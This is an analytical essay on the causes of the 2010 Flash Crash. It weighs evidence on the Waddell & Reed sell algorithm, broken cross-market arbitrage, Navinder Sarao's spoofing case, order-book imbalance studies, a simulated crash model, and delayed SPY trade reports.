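Hunsader's side also held that the algorithm's orders were passive, so they waited for buyers and never removed buy orders from the book. Crossing Wall Street's *The Flash Crash Fairy Tale* quotes the writer Mark Buchanan making this case. According to the staffs' footnotes, however, about 51% of the algorithm's orders were aggressive before the low and about 60% afterwards. The regulators had better evidence on this point because the exchange's records mark which side of each trade was aggressive. Melin's *Official Flash Crash Report Questioned In New Study* describes a later study in which Hunsader again found the seller more passive than the regulators had said, but that study relied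 mainly on prices and volumes.

The two descriptions may be closer than they look. Suppose the program had no instruction about price but placed some of its orders passively. When the market plunged, those orders would sit unfilled above the current price. The program would seem to stop out of caution, fall behind its target, and then need more aggressive orders to catch up. By the exchange's volume counts and the staffs' totals, the program sold about 7% of volume before the low and more than 12% after it. That increase fits this pattern, as does the rise in aggressive orders from 51% to 60%. But a program that deliberately slowed when prices fell would produce much the same figures, so they don't show whether Barclays' algorithm took account of price.

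Dave Cummings, who ran the high-frequency firm Tradebot Systems, argued in a letter reprinted as *Waddell Stupidity Caused Crash* (2010) that the algorithm had worked as designed and that the human error was leaving out a price limit. Waddell & Reed told its financial advisers that there was no evidence its trades had disrupted the market. Cummings had an interest in defending high-frequency trading, and he also answered Nanex by saying that Tradebot had cut back its trading on 6 May. That would clear his firm of dumping contracts, but cutting back also withdraws liquidity.

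Even with passive orders, the sale would have put downward pressure on prices. Each contract sold passively takes a buyer who might have bought from someone else, and sellers who can't find a buyer at the current price have to accept a lower one.

The burst at 2:42:44 has better support. The staffs found that market depth collapsed at about 2:42:40, although the two times are too close to show whether the selling emptied the order book or hit one that had already emptied. Both sides agree that HFTs resold contracts they had bought, but Nanex's data did not identify the other sellers. HFTs are unlikely to account for all of the bursts, because as a group they held only enough to sell 2,000 contracts about three times before having to buy again.

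CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton told aiCIO that the Waddell & Reed sale was the first domino to fall, though it "didn't fall any harder" than the others. Nanex's evidence doesn't refute this, since the HFTs might not have reached their limits if the algorithm hadn't already been selling for ten minutes. But the fact that the sale came first doesn't show that the later steps had to follow. It might have caused only a modest drop in prices if the buyers had been slower to resell.

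### The seller's own trades

Albert Menkveld of VU Amsterdam and Bart Yueshen of INSEAD studied this sequence in more detail, using data from Nanex and the seller. Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013) quotes the conclusion of an early version of their paper, *Anatomy of the Flash Crash*, that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep price drops before the pause. But 300 milliseconds after those trades, there was strong net selling by others and the price fell sharply. The seller aimed for a share of volume but "did not follow it blindly", and timed some sales to catch brief price rises.

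That timing helps explain why a seller who often traded aggressively could look patient in price data. It also makes the 300-millisecond pattern harder to interpret, because brief price rises tend to reverse anyway. Some decline after the seller's trades would be likely even if nobody was reacting to them. The delay is long enough for other programs to have reacted, but that doesn't prove they did.

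In the same version, Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the seller had accepted an extraordinarily large discount, using a calculation based on a model by Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller. In the model's simplest form, the discount that intermediaries require for taking on the seller's risk is

discount = γσ²q / (M + 1),

where q is the quantity for sale, σ² is the variance of the price while they wait for other buyers, γ is each trader's aversion to risk, and M is the number of intermediaries sharing the risk. The discount grows with the size of the sale and the volatility, and shrinks when more intermediaries take part.

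The formula also helps explain the central idea of Menkveld and Yueshen's published article, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Cross-market arbitrage lets a seller of E-minis also draw on buyers of SPY and individual shares. If it stops, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market. In an invented example, 24 intermediaries trade E-minis and arbitrage connects them to another 75 elsewhere. Cutting the connection reduces M + 1 from 100 to 25, so the same sale needs four times the discount, even though nobody has sold more or become more cautious.

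According to Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, this connection weakened just before the crash. Prices for the same shares drifted apart across the dozen or so US stock exchanges, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. E-mini and SPY prices diverged too. At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding, for a profit of about $550 a contract in a market where the gap between buying and selling prices is usually worth $12.50. Arbitrageurs would normally remove such a difference almost instantly.

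The seller sold most of its 75,000 contracts after arbitrage broke down. This is weak evidence about what started the crash, since it sold more than half of them after the low, but it is relevant to CME's point about selling into a rising market. Yueshen found that the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY, and that the continued selling helped widen the gap between them. He estimated that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4 to 5.6% of the value of the sale, by selling too cheaply, and called the seller a victim of the crash.

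Menkveld and Yueshen therefore blamed the interaction of traders, since they found that no single firm's conduct was enough to cause the crash. The seller needed buyers from several markets, other traders sold soon after the seller did, and the arbitrageurs who normally connected the markets had pulled back. The SEC and CFTC staffs had also described an interaction, but they emphasised how arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares. The two effects are compatible. Working arbitrage spreads a fall to other markets, which relieves the market where it began. When arbitrage fails, that market has to absorb the remaining sales alone.

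Other research supports the general idea. *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* reports that measures of fragmentation help explain which price moves were extreme. Dobrev and Schaumburg's *High Frequency Cross Market Trading* contrasts the 2010 crash with a sudden rise in US Treasury prices in 2014, and stresses that high-speed trading across markets helps keep linked prices in line.

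It is harder to show that broken arbitrage caused the crash in the E-mini. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too fast to complete both trades safely, or because they feared that exchanges would cancel one of them. The fall would then have caused the breakdown, which in turn made the fall worse. It is also hard to tell when the breakdown began, because some SPY trades reached the public record late and could make SPY and E-mini prices appear to diverge when they hadn't. In their abstract, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this explanation "suggestive".

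## The Sarao case, the full order book and simulated crashes

The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cover completed trades, so they can't show orders that a trader placed and then cancelled. In April 2015, US authorities said such orders had helped cause the crash. At their request, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. The US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. Miedema and Lynch reported in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash.

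### How the fake orders worked

Sarao's main technique was layering. His program placed four to six large sell orders in the E-mini at successive prices, usually starting three or four ticks above the lowest offer. Other traders could see them, because the exchange shows the ten best price levels on each side of the book. But the orders were unlikely to trade, because buyers would have had to take all the lower offers first and the program moved Sarao's orders whenever the market price moved. The CFTC alleged in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) that these orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders, and that he cancelled over 99% of them without a trade.

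The apparent supply was meant to make other traders sell or accept lower prices. Sarao could sell real contracts first and buy them back more cheaply. When he switched the program off, the price typically recovered, and he could profit from the rise too.

On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the program continuously from 12:17 p.m. until 2:40, offering 3,000 contracts at first and 3,600 from about 2:13. The orders were worth $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the visible book. By the time he cancelled them, they were nearly as large as all the buy orders combined. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 sell orders by hand, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before they traded.

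### What the guilty plea established

A grand jury indicted Sarao in September 2015 on 22 counts: one of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation and one of spoofing. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing on 9 November 2016, two days after his extradition, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The spoofing count concerns orders he placed in March 2014. The specific ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, so it could not apply to the day of the crash. His conduct in 2010 falls under the wire fraud count, which covers a scheme from 2009 to 2014.

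In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted that he had activated the layering program about 14 times on 6 May 2010 and used it to drive the price down. The prosecutors did not mention the crash in the agreement's statement of facts. They based their estimated advisory prison range of 78 to 97 months on his gains of at least $12.87 million over the whole scheme, not on anyone's losses in the crash. Reuters' *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) went further than the statement of facts, reporting that he had pleaded guilty to charges that he contributed to the crash. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

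Sarao came closer to accepting a role in the crash when he settled the civil case. He admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint, accepted a permanent trading ban, and agreed to give up his $12.87 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016) includes a finding that he "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" on 6 May. But the order's only cited source for the link between that imbalance and the crash is the SEC and CFTC staffs' preliminary report, which did not mention spoofing. Because the case never went to trial, no opposing lawyer questioned the experts on that link.

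### The government's evidence on prices

Consultants working for the government compared the order book when Sarao's layering program was on and when it was off. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent LaBerta (2015) reported their figures for a sample of days in April and May 2010. The average imbalance was about 500 contracts when the program was off, and sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000 contracts when it was on. The difference is about the size of Sarao's orders, which averaged 2,600 contracts on 6 May. The comparison therefore shows that he added a lot of sell orders, but not that anyone responded to them.

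The government's expert also found that prices typically fell while the program was on and rebounded afterwards. This is better evidence of an effect, but Sarao chose when to turn the program on. If he turned it on when he already expected prices to fall, some of the decline would have happened anyway. He told the UK regulator that he used such orders when he thought the market was "excessively weak or strong", although in the same reply he lied about how often he did it.

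The CFTC's expert witness, the Berkeley finance professor Terrence Hendershott, concluded only that the layering "contributed to the overall Order Book imbalances and market conditions" that regulators had blamed for the loss of liquidity in the crash, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. A blogger writing as The Professor (2015), in *A Matter of Magnitudes*, objected that Hendershott's own estimates of price impact were too small to support even this. The court found that, over the years of the scheme, a typical run of the layering program lasted about seven minutes, and the price fell by slightly more than one tick on average. By comparison, the E-mini fell by more than 200 ticks in about four minutes during the crash.

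The timing also fits poorly with the government's case. Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40:12, which on the government's account should have let the price recover, but the steep fall began at about 2:41. The CFTC tied his orders to a 3.61% fall between 12:17 and 2:40, before the crash. His manual orders did continue during the crash, and two hours of apparent selling pressure could have kept buyers away even after he cancelled the layered orders. It is therefore more plausible that he helped weaken the market before the crash than that he set it off.

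He had also done much the same thing on other days.

| Day in 2010 | Times he switched layering on | Total minutes active | Net E-mini profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | 60 | 212 | $821,389 |
| 4 May | 31 | 200 | $876,823 |
| 5 May | 18 | 254 | $435,185 |
| 6 May | 14 | 265 | $879,018 |

The single run of layering on 6 May was unusually long, at more than two hours, but the total time was only slightly longer than on the day before. Layering on this scale was clearly not enough to cause a crash by itself. It could still have mattered more on 6 May, when the order book was thinner.

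### Testing the full order book

An economist, a law professor and an astrophysicist tested the government's claim with every change to the ten visible price levels on each side of the E-mini book, recorded to the millisecond. In a draft dated January 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) measured the imbalance as

log₁₀(contracts offered for sale ÷ contracts sought by buyers).

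The measure is 0 when the two sides are equal and 1 when there are ten times as many sell orders as buy orders. In the half hour before the crash, it was far above its usual level only at price levels 5 to 10, where sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The four levels nearest the market were fairly balanced. This roughly matches Sarao's layering, which Hendershott had placed at levels 4 to 7. The imbalance further out may have come from old orders that ended up deeper in the book as the market fell.

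They then tested whether such imbalances predict price changes, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. For each five-second period they estimated

r(t) = β₀ + β₁d(t−1) + error,

where r is the percentage price change, in basis points, and d is the excess of sell orders over buy orders in the previous five seconds. They measured d in units of 2,400 contracts, the size of a typical set of Sarao's orders. At levels 4 to 7, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale predicted a fall of 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. Without 6 May in the sample, the estimate dropped to 0.0084 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

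Comparing 0.0135 with 500 exaggerates the contrast, because Sarao left his orders in the book for hours. If the effect repeated every five seconds and never faded, a seven-minute run with 2,000 contracts would lower the price by about 1 basis point, or nearly half a tick at May 2010 prices. That is not far from the court's average of just over one tick, so the two sides disagree less about the size of a typical effect than their conclusions suggest. For the long run on 6 May, the same calculation gives about 30 basis points, less than a tenth of the 361-basis-point fall over those hours, which came before the crash began. Even doubling the estimate would leave about 300 basis points to be explained by other causes.

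There are two possible explanations for why the estimate drops when 6 May is excluded. Aldrich and colleagues pointed out that the correlation could come from a coincidence on that one day, if Sarao was layering heavily while something else pushed prices down. The effect could also have been larger that day. An average over mostly orderly days can't show how traders respond to a large volume of sell orders when buyers are already leaving, and the draft concedes that some programs may have reacted to the deep imbalance and withdrawn.

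### Cause and foreseeability

Aldrich and colleagues thought that Sarao's orders were probably not a but-for cause of the crash, meaning one without which it would not have happened. They also argued that even if the orders were such a cause, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash. He had used the same methods on many other days without anything comparable happening. The market was so fragile that any of millions of actions might have set off the crash.

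The distinction mattered because US sentencing guidelines define the actual loss from a fraud as the financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable. A court that held Sarao responsible for the crash could therefore have faced an enormous loss figure. The plea agreement avoided this problem by using his gains instead. Another concern was that officials who blamed spoofing for the crash might prosecute spoofers and neglect weaknesses in how the markets were built. The three researchers did not dispute that Sarao had broken the law or had at times created artificial prices.

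They considered the SEC and CFTC staffs' explanation sufficient. To show that an unsettled market was not enough to cause the crash without the large sale, they compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, the E-mini's busiest day for order messages. Volume and price movements before 2:40 p.m. were similar on both days, but trading stayed orderly in August. This fits the view that the crash would not have happened without the Waddell & Reed sale, although a single comparison can't rule out that some other difference between the two days explains the outcome.

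The official explanation is also more compatible with Sarao having contributed to the crash than the draft suggests. An event can have several but-for causes, and the staffs attributed the crash to the state of the market as well as to the sale. If layering had driven away even some of the buyers before 2:40, it would have contributed to the conditions that made the sale so damaging. The small price effects make a large contribution unlikely but don't exclude a small one.

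### A simulated crash

Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with three traders to show how a large sale could set off a crash without any news. Two are fast traders with identical rules, and the third, M, represents all other traders. At each step, the program selects M with a fixed probability and otherwise selects one of the fast traders. M trades immediately 40% of the time and otherwise adds an order to the book, usually near the best price. In the basic version, M is equally likely to buy or sell.

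The fast traders follow a special rule when the price has moved by at least two ticks over two steps. After such a fall, the selected fast trader sells to every buy order at the best price. It then offers one contract for sale at that price and places an order to buy one a tick lower. If the next turn also goes to a fast trader, the price is still falling, so the rule applies again one tick lower. The two fast traders can pass contracts back and forth all the way down, much like the hot-potato trading in the official report. The fall ends when M gets enough turns to stop it with new buy orders. The rule works in reverse when prices rise.

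Each run represents about 17 minutes and counts as a crash if prices move by more than 5% in either direction in about a minute. To imitate the Waddell & Reed sale, the researchers raised the chance that M sells, or adds a sell order, from 50% to 54%. They ran each setting 100 times.

| Chance that M acts at each step | Runs with a crash, no large seller | Runs with a crash, large seller |
|---|---|---|
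| 0.8 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 92% |

The large seller makes crashes more common at every setting in the table, but M's participation matters far more. Cutting it from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the crash rate from zero to 53%, and adding the seller then raises it to 68%. This result supports the official report's account of disappearing buyers more than its account of the 75,000-contract sale.

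The model also omits much of what the staffs described. The simulated seller doesn't speed up as volume rises, so there is no feedback between the sell algorithm and the HFTs' trading. The fast traders have no limits on their holdings, and there is no second market where arbitrageurs could sell. Most importantly, the researchers built in the rule that makes falling prices fall further. The simulation shows that such a rule, with too few other traders present, is enough to produce a crash. Trading records are needed to determine whether real firms followed anything like it on 6 May.

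The model can't settle the argument over Sarao either. None of the simulated traders looks at orders deep in the book, so layered orders there could not affect their decisions.

### What ended the fall?

The SEC and CFTC staffs credited CME's five-second pause with giving the market time to stabilize. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation for why the market stabilized in the public record of SPY trades. Dealers and private trading venues, which handled about 18% of SPY volume that day, report their trades to that record through facilities run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. At 2:42:45, some of these reports began to arrive late, so old, higher prices appeared among the current ones and the reported price of SPY jumped back and forth several times a second.

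To measure how rare these jumps were, the researchers divided each sample day into quarter-second intervals and counted those in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May, all after 2:42:45, and no more than one on any other day.

Under the rules at the time, firms had 90 seconds to report a trade and had to mark it as late only if they missed that deadline. The estimated delay grew steadily and reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18, when the late trades began to carry a warning label. Until then, a program reading the feed could have mistaken old prices for current ones. If uncertainty about the true price made firms withdraw, the bad data could have deepened the crash, and its correction could have brought buyers back.

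The timing of the recovery somewhat supports this idea. According to the draft, prices kept drifting down after the E-mini reopened at 2:45:33 and turned clearly upward only about 15 seconds later, when the late reports also stopped for about five seconds. The staffs put the E-mini's low just before the pause, but the two accounts are compatible if the E-mini slipped after reopening without reaching a new low. In that case, the pause may have helped only indirectly, by letting firms catch up with their reporting.

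However, the warning labels themselves can't have started the recovery, because they appeared about half a minute after prices had turned. The late reports could just as easily have been a symptom of the crash. Their delay grew from nothing to 90 seconds in 213 seconds, as one would expect if the reporting system could handle only about 58% of the trades reaching it. The E-mini was also falling steeply before the first late reports. Aldrich and colleagues called their interpretation preliminary because it depends on which data feeds the trading programs used, which was not public.

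The pause may also have disrupted the link between E-mini and SPY trading. In their data, until 2:45:28, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey responded to E-mini price changes in Chicago within about 7 or 8 milliseconds, close to the fastest the cables between them allowed. After the pause, the response disappeared until about 2:55. The breakdown in arbitrage that Menkveld and Yueshen described had begun a minute before the pause, while SPY orders were still responding to the E-mini, so a communications failure can't explain how it started.

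Aldrich and colleagues suggested that arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits. They had been buying E-minis and selling SPY as prices fell, with few chances to reverse those trades, and many may no longer have had enough money to back new ones. The widest price gaps came after 2:46:30, when the market was already recovering, and new traders took several minutes to arrive and close them.
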